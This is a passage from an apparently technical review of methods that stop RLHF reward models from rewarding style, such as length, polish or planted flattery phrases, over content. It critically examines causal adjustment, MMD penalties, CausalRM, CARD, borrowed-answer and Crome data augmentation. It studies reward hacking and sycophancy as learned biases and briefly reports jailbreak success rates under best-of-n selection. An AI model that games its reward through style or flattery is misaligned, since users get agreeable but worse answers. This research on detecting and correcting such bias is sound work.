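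The published algorithm estimates the formula incorrectly. The formula requires the preference rate among labels that people gave in context u, but the algorithm draws contexts at random and attaches the same label to each, regardless of the context in which the label was given.

Suppose 80% of people in one Reddit community prefer the more formal of two answers, compared with 40% in another, and 90% of the labels come from the first. The observed preference rate is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76%. Weighting the communities equally, as Le and colleagues do when there are few contexts, should give 60%. But if the algorithm attaches every label to both communities, the training data show a 76% preference in each, and so does their average. With enough data and a flexible enough policy, the policy would therefore learn the unadjusted preferences. The gains in accuracy may be real, but they need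 another explanation, such as the benefit of training on several variations of each prompt.

Even a correct estimate would still include the effect of style, because the cause in the formula is the whole prompt and pair of answers, including their style. If people in every community like long answers, averaging over communities gives a policy that writes long answers.

### When the measure of content is noisy

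In the earlier user-engagement simulation from *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, ratings equal 2·C plus random noise, so length has no direct effect on them. But a regression on length and a noisy measure of content still gives length a weight of about 0.53. Statisticians call this residual confounding, because the noisy measure accounts for only part of the difference in content.

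A smaller example makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Let engagement have a variance of 1, and let content and length each equal engagement plus independent noise with a variance of 0.5. The content measure adds further noise with a variance of 0.5, and the rating is exactly 2·C. The best linear prediction of the rating is then

1.25 × measured content + 0.5 × length.

The weight on content is too low and the weight on length should be zero.

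The paper's remedy is double machine learning, which "partials out" length. The analyst first predicts both the rating and the content measure from length. The analyst then regresses one set of residuals, the parts these predictions miss, on the other. The paper reports that the corrected reward model gives length a weight of about zero, its true value.

In a linear model, however, partialling out length gives the same coefficient on content as an ordinary regression that includes length. In the example it is 1.25 again, not 2. The length weight is zero only because the final regression has no length term. If raters did like length, and the rating were 2·C + length, the residuals would be the same, so the procedure would again give 1.25 for content and zero for length. The procedure therefore cannot show whether length affects ratings.

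The resulting score resists padding, as the simulation showed, but so does any score that leaves length out. A developer who never recorded length would get a different coefficient on measured content (1.5 in the example), but the score would rank every answer in the same order. Leaving length out also makes predictions slightly worse. In the example, measured content alone explains 75% of the variation in ratings, while measured content and length explain 79%.

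The developer must also apply the coefficient to the content measure itself. Applying it to the residual would give a score of 1.25 × (measured content − 0.67 × length), which subtracts 0.83 points for every extra unit of length, the same overcorrection as in calibration.

To find out whether length really matters, the analyst needs more information about content. One option is a second measure whose errors are unrelated to those of the first, such as another expert's assessment. The covariance of the two measures gives the variance of content without the noise, 1.5 in the example instead of 2. Using that value in the regression gives the correct weights of 2 for content and zero for length. If raters did like length, this method would detect it. Recording user engagement would also bring the length weight to zero, but the content weight would fall to 1 because the content measure would still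 be noisy.

### Style that carries content, and style that nobody records

When content affects style, adjusting for style removes part of content's effect. In the earlier example, adjustment reduced the effect from 56 points to 44. If the missing 12 points come from an explanation that the reader needed, they should count toward the rating.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* treats style as a mediator when it discusses reward hacking, and proposes an instrumental variable instead of adjustment. An instrument is a variable that changes the cause of interest and affects the outcome only through that cause. The effect is then the instrument's covariance with the outcome divided by its covariance with the cause.

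The paper suggests using randomly assigned templates as an instrument, because they constrain an answer's format independently of its content. Such templates could help an analyst estimate the effect of format, but they would not isolate the effect of content, since they would change ratings through format. To estimate the effect of content, the experimenter would have to randomise something that changes content and leaves format alone, such as whether an answer contains a factual error.

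Unrecorded style causes the opposite error. In Arena's regression, a model's score includes everything about its answers that affects votes and that the listed features do not explain. Suppose two models give equally good answers of the same length and layout, but one is warmer, and its warmth adds 0.3 to its log-odds of winning a vote. The warmer model will win 57% of their comparisons, and style control will count the whole advantage as substance unless the regression includes a measure of tone. The sentiment feature may capture some of the advantage, but a count of emojis and a five-level scale are rough measures of warmth, and voters may respond to warmth that these measures miss.

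## Penalties and representations that make the score ignore style

The corrections described so far estimate what style adds to a score and then remove it. Developers can also train the reward model to give a score that would stay the same if only the answer's style had been different, a property called counterfactual invariance. Nobody can observe this property directly in ordinary data, so training methods enforce a measurable property instead. Which one they should enforce depends on the causal graph.

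### What counterfactual invariance requires

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, defined the property for any model that makes a prediction from a text. In the terms used here, T is a prompt with its answer. T(s) is the version of T that would have existed with style s, if everything that style does not influence had stayed the same. A reward model r is counterfactually invariant to style if

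r(T(s)) = r(T(s′)) for all styles s and s′,

apart from a set of texts with probability zero. For example, the wrong answer about boiling water on a mountain would have to get the same score with or without its heading and bullet points.

The definition of invariance compares texts that differ only in style. Ordinary data lack such pairs, and rewriting seldom produces them. Veitch and colleagues instead derive properties that an invariant score must have in ordinary data, provided the style or a proxy for it is recorded.

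They show that a score is invariant to style exactly when it depends only on the part of the text that style does not influence. This can exclude useful content. In one of their examples, an enthusiastic reviewer writes a longer and more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. Because the enthusiasm causes the detail, a score invariant to enthusiasm must ignore the detail. Similarly, if asking for a longer answer produces an extra explanation, a score invariant to length can't give credit for that explanation. If the explanation instead makes the answer longer, the score can reward the explanation but not the length.

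### Which independence follows from which graph

An invariant score can still be correlated with the label, and the label with style. Whether the score should be independent of style therefore depends on how the data arose. Veitch and colleagues analyse three cases:

| How the data arose | What an invariant score must satisfy |
|---|---|
| The text affects the label, and style and label share a common cause | Independent of style |
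| The text affects the label, and someone selected the data by style and label | Independent of style among texts with the same label |
| The label affects the text | Independent of style among texts with the same label |

The case with selection also requires that, once we know the style and the part of the text that style does not influence, the rest of the text adds no information about the label.

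Readers vote on whether a product review is helpful after reading it, so the text affects the label. The label affects the text when someone gives a film one star and then writes a review to explain the rating. Preference labels are usually like the helpfulness votes, but they are like the film ratings if a researcher adds a phrase to answers that raters have already preferred.

Enforcing the wrong independence can reduce accuracy. In one experiment, Veitch and colleagues altered the words "the" and "a" in clothing reviews so that their spelling carried an artificial signal correlated with the review's rating. Here the rating affects the text, so the score should be independent of the signal among reviews with the same rating. The researchers measured the share of predictions that changed when they switched the signal. Penalizing dependence among reviews with the same rating reduced this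 share to 1.4%. Penalizing dependence across all reviews got it no lower than 2.8%, and strong versions of that penalty greatly reduced accuracy.

In another experiment, the model predicted whether a product belonged to the "Clothing" category, and the researchers swapped positive and negative adjectives in the product's reviews. The category affects the text, and the mismatched penalty made predictions more sensitive to the swap.

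A matching penalty also helped when the correlation changed. Veitch and colleagues trained classifiers on reviews in which positive sentiment usually went with a low helpfulness label. When they reversed that association in the test data, the classifier trained without the penalty did worse than chance. Classifiers trained with the penalty did better on the reversed data, but were somewhat less accurate on data like the training set.

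These results assume that nothing else links style to the part of the text that style does not influence. Veitch and colleagues call this assumption the main limitation of their work. The limitation matters a great deal for preference labels because the assumption fails whenever content and style share a common cause.

In the earlier example, raters judge content alone. Answer 1 has the better content in 80% of pairs when it is the more polished answer and in 20% when it is the plainer one. Among pairs where raters chose answer 1, the figures are 92% and 40%. A score based purely on content is therefore correlated with polish whether or not we condition on the label, so either penalty would push the reward model away from that score.

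### A penalty on differences between styles

Wang and colleagues apply this approach to reward models. To make scores independent of a spurious factor, their method divides the factor into bins, such as ranges of length, and penalises the reward model if the distribution of scores differs between bins.

They measure the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. This is the largest gap between the averages of two distributions after a function from a chosen class has transformed the scores. In practice, one computes its square from the similarity k of pairs of scores:

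MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)].

Here a and a′ are scores from one bin, b and b′ are scores from another, and k is close to 1 when two scores are close together. The MMD is positive when scores within a bin are more similar to each other than to scores from the other bin. With a Gaussian similarity function, it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so matching the averages is not enough to make it zero.

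The full training loss is

−E[log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))] + λ Σₘ,ₘ′ MMD(Pₘ, Pₘ′),

where Pₘ is the distribution of scores in bin m, the sum covers all pairs of bins, and λ controls the strength of the penalty. The unconditional variant puts all answers into the bins together. The conditional variant applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers, which enforces independence given the label.

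Wang and colleagues tried 10, 20 and 30 bins for length. More bins track length more closely but leave fewer answers in each. A batch of 128 pairs spread over 30 bins has only eight or nine answers per bin, which makes the comparison noisy.

### The planted-flattery test

To test the method on flattery, Wang and colleagues used questions in which a user tentatively suggests the correct answer. They added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer with 80% probability and to the rejected answer with 20% probability. They then trained policies against the different reward models, sampled 50 answers to each test prompt, and counted the prompts for which all 50 answers contained the phrase.

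| Reward model | Prompts with the phrase in all 50 answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.67% |
| Unconditional penalty | 62.64% |
| Conditional penalty | 19.78% |

Veitch and colleagues' analysis would predict the conditional penalty's advantage. The label determined how likely each answer was to get the phrase, so the phrase is independent of content among preferred answers and among rejected ones. But 80% of the answers with the phrase are preferred, compared with 20% of the answers without it.

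Suppose a reward model scores every preferred answer 1 and every rejected answer 0. The conditional penalty is zero because all the preferred answers have the same score, as do all the rejected ones. The unconditional penalty is positive because the squared MMD between answers with and without the phrase is 0.28, using a Gaussian similarity function of width 1. If the score could depend only on correctness and the phrase, the reward model would have to give correct answers with the phrase the same score as wrong answers without it to remove this penalty completely.

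The published percentages do not show how often the policies used the phrase, because a prompt counts as a success even if 49 of its 50 answers are flattering. If every answer had the same chance of containing the phrase, the conditional penalty's 19.78% would correspond to a chance of about 97%, compared with 99.8% for the ordinary reward model. That chance probably differs between prompts, so the true rate under the conditional penalty may be much lower, but the published percentages cannot confirm this.

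The phrase was also true in these prompts, because the user had suggested the correct answer. The experiment is good evidence that the penalty weakens a planted habit. Testing whether it stops a policy from agreeing with mistakes would require prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer.

### Length, reviews and discrimination

Wang and colleagues compared policies trained with their penalty against policies trained with an ordinary reward model and an explicit length penalty. The policies trained with their penalty achieved higher win rates against the starting model. Reward models trained with a stronger version of their penalty also ranked shorter answers higher. This trend shows that the penalty reduces the reward for length, but it doesn't show when to stop strengthening it, since a reward model that had become biased against long answers would produce the same trend.

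They also tested sentiment classification on Yelp, IMDB and Amazon reviews, choosing the training reviews so that every positive one mentioned a particular concept, such as food. The table averages the published results over three concepts per dataset. Accuracy is measured on reviews that mention the concept, and bias is the average size of a score for how far the concept itself shifts predictions.

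| Dataset | Accuracy: ordinary / unconditional / conditional | Bias: ordinary / unconditional / conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70.1% / 97.7% / 98.6% | 13.9 / 3.8 / 0.6 |
| IMDB | 73.9% / 88.0% / 57.6% | 18.2 / 11.7 / 6.2 |
| Amazon | 67.0% / 65.3% / 82.4% | 9.9 / 2.3 / 1.8 |

The conditional variant had the least bias on all three datasets, but on IMDB its accuracy fell to 57.6%, not far above guessing. Low bias means little at that accuracy, because a classifier that guesses at random is also unbiased. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* shows this in a similar test, where a reward model with random scores had the lowest bias.

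The theory does not explain the loss on IMDB. Each review appears with both its correct and its incorrect label, so a score that tracked only correctness would satisfy both penalties. The strength of the penalty may have mattered, because Wang and colleagues used a λ of 0.3 for the conditional variant on IMDB but 0.1 on the other datasets. They leave the trade-off for future work.

A further test penalised differences in scores between 60 demographic groups. On average, a measure of discrimination in the policies' decisions fell from 0.121 with the ordinary reward model to 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the unconditional one. But when names only implied a person's gender, the effect of gender on decisions rose from 0.181 to 0.264 under the conditional penalty.

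### What matching distributions can miss

Even when the graph implies the independence, a score can satisfy it without being invariant, because the penalty compares groups of answers rather than versions of the same answer. Suppose confident wording raises the score of every science answer from 0 to 1 and lowers the score of every piece of personal advice from 1 to 0. If each style has as many science answers as advice answers, half the answers in each style score 1, so the penalty is zero even though changing any answer's style would change its score.

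Veitch and colleagues acknowledge this gap and add that independence can also be misleading if some styles never occur in the training data or if the graph omits a common cause. The section on adjustment gave an example of the problem with omitting a common cause, the score 1.0·C − 0.6·S, which is uncorrelated with polish but still penalises it.

Comparing scores across prompts is also a problem because adding a constant to the scores of all answers to one prompt can change the MMD penalty without changing the preference loss. Suppose requests for essays get long answers and questions about dates get short ones. If long answers score too high, training can reduce the penalty by lowering the scores of all answers to the essay requests. The reward model would still give the longer of two answers to the same request a higher score, which is the preference that affects the policy.

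A developer should therefore test a penalised model by changing the style of individual answers, even if the penalty has fallen to zero.

### Splitting the representation without naming the style

Wang and colleagues' penalty requires a developer to name and measure the unwanted feature. CausalRM, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, tries to avoid this. It converts the reward model's internal representation of an answer, h, into two lists of numbers: 128 for the causal factors, zᶜ, and 512 for the non-causal ones, zⁿ. The final layer computes the reward from zᶜ alone. The training loss is

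L_pref + λ₁·KL(zᶜ) + λ₂·L_rec + λ₃·KL(zⁿ) − λ₄·L_adv.

Its terms have different jobs:

- L_pref is the usual preference loss, which encourages zᶜ to predict the labels.
- The KL terms measure how far each list departs from standard random noise. Penalising them limits how much information the lists carry about the answer.
- L_rec is the error in reconstructing h from the two lists together, and it discourages the model from discarding information.
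- L_adv is the preference loss of an adversary, a small model that tries to predict the label from zⁿ. The adversary learns to reduce this loss, while the rest of the network learns to increase it.

If the adversary fails, zⁿ contains nothing the adversary can use to predict the label. This separates information that predicts labels from information that doesn't, which is different from separating content from style. When raters like polish, polish predicts the label, so the preference loss encourages the network to put it into zᶜ and the adversary drives it out of zⁿ. The same happens to a planted phrase. Of the five terms, only the KL penalty on zᶜ discourages the reward from using such features, and it also discourages the use of content.

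Yang and colleagues nevertheless report strong results. To measure sensitivity to length, they grouped the preferred solutions to math problems by length and calculated the standard deviation of the groups' average scores. They also added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred and 20% of rejected answers in a dialogue dataset. In the test data, the phrase appeared with a probability of 30% in both kinds of answer, so it no longer helped predict the label.

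| Method | Sensitivity to length | Accuracy after planting the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 0.12 | 66.7% |
| MMD penalty | 0.09 | 67.1% |
| One compressed representation | 0.14 | 66.8% |
| CausalRM | 0.03 | 70.6% |

An ordinary reward model reached 59.2% accuracy in the phrase test, 11.4 points lower than when the phrase was not planted in the training and test data. CausalRM lost only 1.7 points. Most of the improvement does not depend on splitting the representation, since a single compressed representation already raised accuracy to 66.8%. Removing the adversary from CausalRM reduced its accuracy to 67.3%, and removing both KL terms reduced it to 46.0%. The adversary therefore helps, but it is unclear why, since the phrase predicts the training labels.

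The length result is also hard to interpret causally because longer solutions often belong to harder problems, so even a reward model that ignored length might score them differently. Yang and colleagues tested more directly whether the models responded to content by changing only the final answer of a solution, from correct to wrong or the reverse. CausalRM's score fell in 86.1% of the cases where they introduced an error and rose in 86.6% of the cases where they corrected one. The ordinary reward model's score moved in the right direction in 65.0% and 63.7% of those cases, respectively. CausalRM's flat response to length evidently did not come from ignoring the solutions altogether.

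Yang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a model can recover the causal factors up to an invertible transformation (a relabelling that loses no information). The proof requires data from several environments that differ only in their non-causal factors, and a learned representation with the same distribution in all of them. The training loss has no term that compares environments, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the causal factors. The proof also assumes that style has no effect on the reward once the causal factors are fixed, which is false if the reward comes from raters who like polish.

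### When content can be recovered

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* examines more generally when a model can separate the wanted latent features from the spurious ones. It covers the case where the developer has a surrogate for the unwanted style, such as a record of length, and the case where the developer has only labels from different people.

When a surrogate is available, the paper assumes that latent features generate the text and that the text determines them uniquely. Some of these features depend on the surrogate and the rest are independent of it. The surrogate must affect the dependent features strongly enough that the probability of any set of latent values differs between at least two surrogate values, unless the set can be described by the independent features alone. A model that reproduces the joint distribution of text and surrogate can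 then recover the independent features, up to an invertible transformation.

The guarantee depends on the paper's definition of the wanted features as the largest set of latent features that are independent of the surrogate. If correct answers tend to be longer, correctness falls outside that set. The method would then remove it along with length, and the theorem would still hold.

Without a surrogate, the paper relies on disagreement between labellers. Each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of some of the latent features plus noise. The theorem requires the features and the labellers' weights to vary enough, and it then recovers the features that all the labellers use. These are the wanted features if two further conditions hold:

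- every labeller cares about every wanted feature;
- no spurious feature influences every labeller.

For example, suppose one labeller responds to correctness, relevance and length, and another to correctness, relevance and tone. They share correctness and relevance, so the method can discard length and tone. If both like long answers, the method treats length as content. If one of them ignores relevance, the method discards relevance as if it were style. The paper acknowledges that a spurious feature everyone uses would be indistinguishable from a genuine one. The method therefore cannot remove widespread preferences, such as the liking for list structure in the rewriting experiments.

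The paper's experiments cover only the case with a surrogate. Its method, CARD, trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a text into latent variables and reconstructs it. A penalty discourages dependence between the wanted variables and the surrogate. A separate reward model then learns from the wanted variables alone. On synthetic data, where the true features were known, the recovered and true features predicted each other with an average R² of 0.83 (1 is perfect).

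On text, the researchers varied how strongly a planted phrase or concept was associated with the preferred answer and recorded each model's lowest accuracy.

| Reward model | Flattery | Concepts in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 31% |
| Wang and colleagues' penalty | 54% | 34% |
| CARD | 63% | 60% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

CARD was the only trained model that clearly beat random scores on both tests, but 63% is still low for a choice between two answers. In the flattery test, CARD scored within five points of a model trained without the planted phrase, so the other model cannot have done much better. BERT, the small language model that the researchers used to process the texts, may have been poor at recognising correct answers, and removing style does not fix that weakness.

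### Hiding the rater's aim

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use adversarial training for a different purpose, to make the reward model rely less on the type of prompt as a clue to what the labeller wanted. In their earlier example with helpfulness and harmlessness labellers, the reward model has to predict what a labeller with either aim would prefer. The adversary is trained to predict the aim from the model's representation of the text, and the reward model is trained to keep that information out of the representation.

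This approach needs labellers with different aims to judge the same types of prompt. When each group judged only its own type, the adversarial model's accuracy fell below 55%. The adversary makes the problem harder, because a representation can then hide the aim only by also hiding the type of prompt, which may be needed to judge the answer. Better training cannot supply the missing judgments, but asking each group to label some of the other's prompts would.

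### Invariance in the policy

A reward model's sensitivity to irrelevant details can affect the answers a policy writes. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, studied details in the prompt. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in a person's race or gender, and labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer.

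In one study, a public reward model gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt described a white or male person. If every answer to a prompt got the same bonus, this would not affect training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. But the reward model may also rank answers differently for different people. If it scores a warm tone higher for one group and a direct list higher for another, the policy learns to write in different styles for the two groups.

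Demir and colleagues started with a policy trained on conversations that did not mention people. Ordinary GRPO made its answers more helpful but increased the differences between groups. To counter this, they tried several changes to training, one of which penalises the gap between the average rewards for the two prompts in a pair:

½(μ − μ′)².

Here μ and μ′ are the average rewards of the policy's answers to each prompt. Again, scores for different prompts have no common zero point, so the averages can differ even if the answers are equally good. An improved version scores both sets of answers under the same prompt, after swapping words such as "he" and "she" where necessary, so that any constant bonus for that prompt cancels.

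Language models rated this version highest when they judged the answers for differences in substance, tone, assumed ability and unnecessary comments about demographics. Another method, which made the policy's next-word probabilities similar for the two prompts, did well on multiple-choice tests but much worse on open-ended answers. Its answers to the two prompts began similarly but then diverged, and it often inserted short demographic phrases.

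All the methods slowed the growth of bias during training, but none prevented it. Even with the improved version, the reward model scored answers written for the person in the prompt higher than the swapped ones, by an average of 0.41 to 0.97 points. Matching average rewards has the same limit as matching score distributions, since two sets of answers can earn equal rewards and still give different advice.

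## Changing the training data by intervention

Instead of constraining the score with a penalty, developers can change the training data so that style no longer predicts which answer wins. They can write new answers, put old answers into new pairs, or collect labels differently. These are interventions in the causal sense, because the developer sets the content, style or prompt of a pair instead of accepting whatever occurred. How much this helps depends on whether the reward model scores polished answers higher because raters like polish or because polish correlates with content.

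### What an added pair can teach

In the earlier invented example, the better answer is also the more polished one in 80% of pairs. Suppose a developer tosses a coin to decide which answer in each pair gets the polish, so that content and style agree in half of all pairs. If raters judge content alone, polish no longer predicts which answer will win, so the best weight on it is zero, however poorly the reward model identifies the better content. Without the coin toss, a model that identified the better content in 75% of pairs gave polish a weight of 0.48.

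If raters like polish, the reward model still learns a style weight of 0.5 with the coin toss, because the raters' log-odds are still 1.0·C + 0.5·S. The coin toss only reduces by about 26% the number of labels needed to estimate that weight equally precisely.

To remove the style weight, the developer has to overrule the raters, for example by adding pairs with equal content and unequal polish and labelling them as ties. A tie counts as half a win for each answer. The best-fitting style weight falls from 0.5 to 0.17 with one added tie per original pair, and to 0.02 with ten. The content weight rises from 1.0 to 1.16 and then 1.24, because some of the preferences that were predicted from polish are now predicted from content. The larger content weight doesn't harm the ranking, since a score that depends only on content puts answers in the same order whatever the size of the weight.

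### Borrowing answers from other prompts

Liu and colleagues change the data without writing any new text. They take a prompt with its preferred and rejected answers, then borrow both answers from each of two other prompts chosen at random. Six answers make 15 possible pairs, and three rules label them:

- If both answers belong to the prompt, the original winner wins.
- If only one answer belongs to the prompt, that answer wins.
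- If neither belongs to it, the pair is a tie.

Of the 15 pairs, one is the original, eight combine an on-topic answer with a borrowed one, and six contain two borrowed answers. The rule for mixed pairs assumes that even a rejected answer is acceptable for its own prompt, which is usually reasonable because a language model wrote it for that prompt.

The eight mixed pairs balance style without anyone measuring it. The on-topic answer always wins, but it is the original winner in four pairs and the original loser in the other four. The borrowed answers that lose are also split evenly between original winners and original losers. Any feature that is more common among the original winners, such as length, is therefore equally common among the winners and losers of the mixed pairs. In the original data, about 60% of the winners were longer than their rivals. Adding all eight mixed pairs would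 lower that share to about 51%.

Liu and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of the new pairs and added only those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. Training then used 2.4 million pairs instead of 700,000. In this set the winners are on average slightly shorter than the losers, probably because the filter kept many pairs in which the ordinary model had scored a long borrowed answer too highly.

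They tested the method with a pairwise reward model, which reads both answers together and predicts the winner instead of scoring each answer separately. The table shows the model's accuracy on RewardBench.

| Category | Ordinary training | With borrowed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.77% | 96.51% |
| Chat-Hard | 51.54% | 65.57% |
| Safety | 78.54% | 83.90% |
| Reasoning | 94.58% | 90.62% |
| Average | 80.61% | 84.15% |

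The 14-point gain on Chat-Hard, a set of harder chat comparisons, accounts for nearly all the improvement in the average. The changes in the other three categories almost cancel each other out.

The effect on policies was larger. Liu and colleagues used each reward model to label answers, then trained a policy on those labels with DPO. On AlpacaEval, the length-controlled win rate rose from 33.46% to 52.49%. The raw win rate rose only from 41.07% to 43.31%, but the average answer became 29% shorter, which raises the length-controlled rate.

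The new model's advantage over the ordinary one also grew under stronger selection, from 11 points on the length-controlled rate when the reward model picked the best of 8 answers to 22 points when it picked the best of 64.

It is less clear which part of the method produced these gains. Leaving out the ties lowered the length-controlled win rate by less than a point, to 51.73%, so most of the gain came from the mixed pairs. But mixed pairs also train a reward model to recognize whether an answer fits the prompt, which could improve its judgment even if it still favored long answers. The new model also trained on more than three times as many pairs, which could explain some of the gain.

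### Whether the arrow disappears

Liu and colleagues make a stronger claim in their Proposition 3.2. It states that if a reward model trains on the original and added pairs, the graph has no arrow from artifact to label. Their proof uses two independences that hold in the graph without this arrow:

- The artifact is independent of the label given the two answers.
- The artifact is independent of the label given the contextual signal.

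They argue that an arrow would violate both independences and so contradict the added pairs.

Conditioning on the two answers cannot show whether the arrow exists. The artifact depends only on those answers, so fixing both texts also fixes their lengths and their bold type. A quantity that cannot vary is independent of the label, whether or not raters like bold type. The independence could fail only if the artifact had some randomness beyond the two texts. Liu and colleagues include such a random term in the proof of their earlier proposition, but the length of a given text has none. Showing the same two answers under another prompt can change the label, which shows that the prompt matters but doesn't rule out an effect of the artifact.

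Conditioning on the signal is an informative test because pairs with the same signal can differ in bold type. However, the added pairs cover only extreme values of the signal, which is very large when one answer is on topic and the other is not, and zero when neither is. The original pairs lie in between and keep their labels, so if raters prefer bold type when both answers are on topic, the combined data still contain that preference.

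A reward model can fit all of these pairs and keep the preference too. Suppose it gives every off-topic answer a score of 0 and every on-topic answer a score of

10 + c + 0.5·s,

where c is 1 for good content, s is 1 for polish, and both are otherwise 0. Two borrowed answers then tie, and an on-topic answer beats a borrowed one more than 99.99% of the time, as the rules require. Polish is still worth half a point whenever both answers are on topic. Those are the comparisons that matter for a policy, which rarely writes answers to the wrong question.

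A real network may have difficulty learning a preference for polish that applies only to on-topic answers. If it had to use one style weight for every pair, the six ties per original pair would reduce that weight from 0.5 to about 0.07. This may be why the method works in practice. In Liu and colleagues' test with a planted phrase, the new reward model selected answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary one did, which is evidence that the trained model's preference for the phrase was weaker. The arrow from style to the human label remains, because adding pairs does not change how people rate answers.

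### Changing one content attribute at a time

Srivastava and colleagues consider borrowed answers a coarse tool, because two answers to different prompts differ in almost every way. Their method, Crome, writes new answers that differ from old ones in a chosen respect:

1. A language model lists the content attributes that matter for a prompt, such as accuracy.
2. It rewrites a rejected answer to improve one attribute, or a preferred answer to make one worse. The better version wins.
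3. The researchers place pairs of answers under an unrelated prompt and label them as ties.
4. They keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

In one example, a user asks for a table of two causes of global warming, and the accuracy upgrade adds an explanation of how greenhouse gases trap heat. In an example of a tie, the question is about programming for two types of serial connection, and both responses summarize the themes in a seventeenth-century comedy.

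The training loss has one term for pairs with a winner and another for ties:

−Σ log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) + λ Σ ½[−log σ(d) − log σ(−d)].

Here d is the difference between the scores of two tied answers, and λ is 1 in the experiments. The tie term is smallest, at 0.69 per pair, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they are two points apart. The 2025 version of the paper has an extra minus sign on this term, presumably a misprint. It would encourage large gaps between tied answers.

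The ties are necessary because an upgrade also changes style. The more accurate answer about global warming is longer, so on its own this pair could teach a reward model to prefer longer answers. The tie presents the same difference in length under an unrelated prompt, where neither answer is preferred. But like borrowed answers, these ties don't stop a reward model from rewarding length in on-topic answers.

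Srivastava and colleagues compared them with two kinds of tie that keep the original prompt:

| Kind of tie | How they make it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated prompt | Put both answers under a question that neither addresses | Says nothing about on-topic answers |
| Matched content | Give the rejected answer the content of the preferred one, but keep its style | The content may not match exactly |
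| Paraphrase | Reword an answer | The rewording may change the content |

Adding any of these worked better than using the upgrades and downgrades alone. Unrelated prompts gave the highest average on RewardBench. Matched content did best on reWordBench, a version of RewardBench with reworded and reformatted texts, beating Liu and colleagues' method by 12.5 points. This fits the idea that on-topic ties close the loophole, because reWordBench changes how on-topic answers are presented. But it is only one comparison, and the kinds of tie differ in other ways.

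### What the theorem for Crome assumes

Srivastava and colleagues also prove that content rewrites can reveal what determines the true reward, even with a very large number of style features. Suppose there are k content attributes, ℓ style features and m rewritten pairs. The error in the estimated reward coefficients is then at most of the order of

T · (1/k + √(log(k + ℓ)/m)),

where T is the total size of all but the largest coefficients, of which there are roughly k. The number of style features appears only inside a logarithm. With five content attributes, going from 100 style features to 10,000 raises the square-root term by only about 40%.

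A perfect rewrite changes one content attribute and no style features, so the effect of style on its own cancels when the analyst subtracts one score from the other. The rewritten pairs then contain no information about that effect. The theorem uses the lasso, a regression method that penalises nonzero coefficients and so sets its estimate of that effect to zero.

The proof needs several idealised assumptions:

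- Every attribute is either present or absent.
- The true reward depends only on content attributes and on interactions between pairs of them, and few of these matter.
- Content attributes do not affect style.
- Each rewrite flips one content attribute and holds the others fixed.

The longer, more accurate answer about global warming violates the theorem's assumption that content does not affect style. Crome's training also differs from the theorem's setting because it fits a neural network without the lasso penalty and includes the original labels, in which style may predict the winner. Srivastava and colleagues describe the theorem as an indication of how Crome might work rather than a prediction of its performance.

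### How well Crome performed

The main experiments used Gemini 2.0 Flash to write the new answers and Gemma-2-9B as the basis for the reward models. The table gives RewardBench accuracy in per cent. "RRM" is the method with borrowed answers.

| Category | Pairwise model: ordinary / RRM / Crome | Separate scores: ordinary / RRM / Crome |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.90 / 97.12 / 97.54 | 97.26 / 97.21 / 96.28 |
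| Chat-Hard | 63.64 / 71.05 / 72.30 | 58.85 / 69.15 / 65.83 |
| Safety | 77.48 / 74.70 / 87.14 | 69.30 / 73.13 / 84.05 |
| Reasoning | 85.88 / 87.27 / 94.39 | 91.17 / 94.35 / 95.70 |
| Average | 81.22 / 82.54 / 87.84 | 79.14 / 83.46 / 85.46 |

Crome had the best average in both formats, mostly because of its safety and reasoning scores. On Chat-Hard, it did worse than RRM when the reward model scored answers separately. Across three base models and two formats, it scored 1.0 to 3.3 points below RRM on Chat-Hard in three of six cases.

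Some of Crome's gain may have little to do with style, because Gemini's rewrites also pass on its knowledge of what makes an answer accurate or safe, which RRM does not receive. When Srivastava and colleagues used the open model Gemma-3-27B to write the answers instead, Crome's lead over RRM in the pairwise format fell from 5.3 points to 2.6.

On reWordBench, Crome reached 72.7% accuracy, compared with 64.7% for RRM. Most of this 8-point lead reflects Crome's higher accuracy on the original texts rather than greater resistance to rewording. Rewording reduced Crome's accuracy by 19.8% and RRM's by 21.5%, relative to their accuracy on the originals.

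On a set of harmful prompts, each reward model picked the best of several answers from the same policy. Attacks succeeded more often with 32 candidates than with two under all three models, but the increase was smallest for Crome. With two candidates, about 32–33% of the attacks succeeded under each model. With 32, the rate was 42.1% for the ordinary model, 41.7% for RRM and 39.4% for Crome.

### Same meaning, different length

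In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) focus on length and rewrite answers in two ways. The first keeps an answer's meaning but changes its length, for example by adding or deleting filler. The second keeps the length about the same but makes the content worse, for example by removing details or substituting wrong information.

Kim and colleagues use the rewrites that preserve meaning to detect length bias. Suppose a reward model prefers a long answer A to a shorter answer B. GPT-4o-mini shortens A to about the length of B, producing A′. If the reward model now prefers B to A′, its preference has flipped. A pair counts as biased if more than half of such changes, to either answer, produce a flip. By this test, 47% of 49,861 pairs were biased. Kim and colleagues had selected pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer, so the figure does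 not describe preference data in general.

For each biased pair, they trained the reward model to prefer B to A′ and to prefer A to the equally long version with worse content. The training set contained about 412,000 pairs.

A reward model labels the pair A′ and B, because Kim and colleagues discarded the original human labels. If GPT-4o-mini dropped a useful detail while shortening A, switching the preference to B would be correct, but the method would record the switch as length bias.

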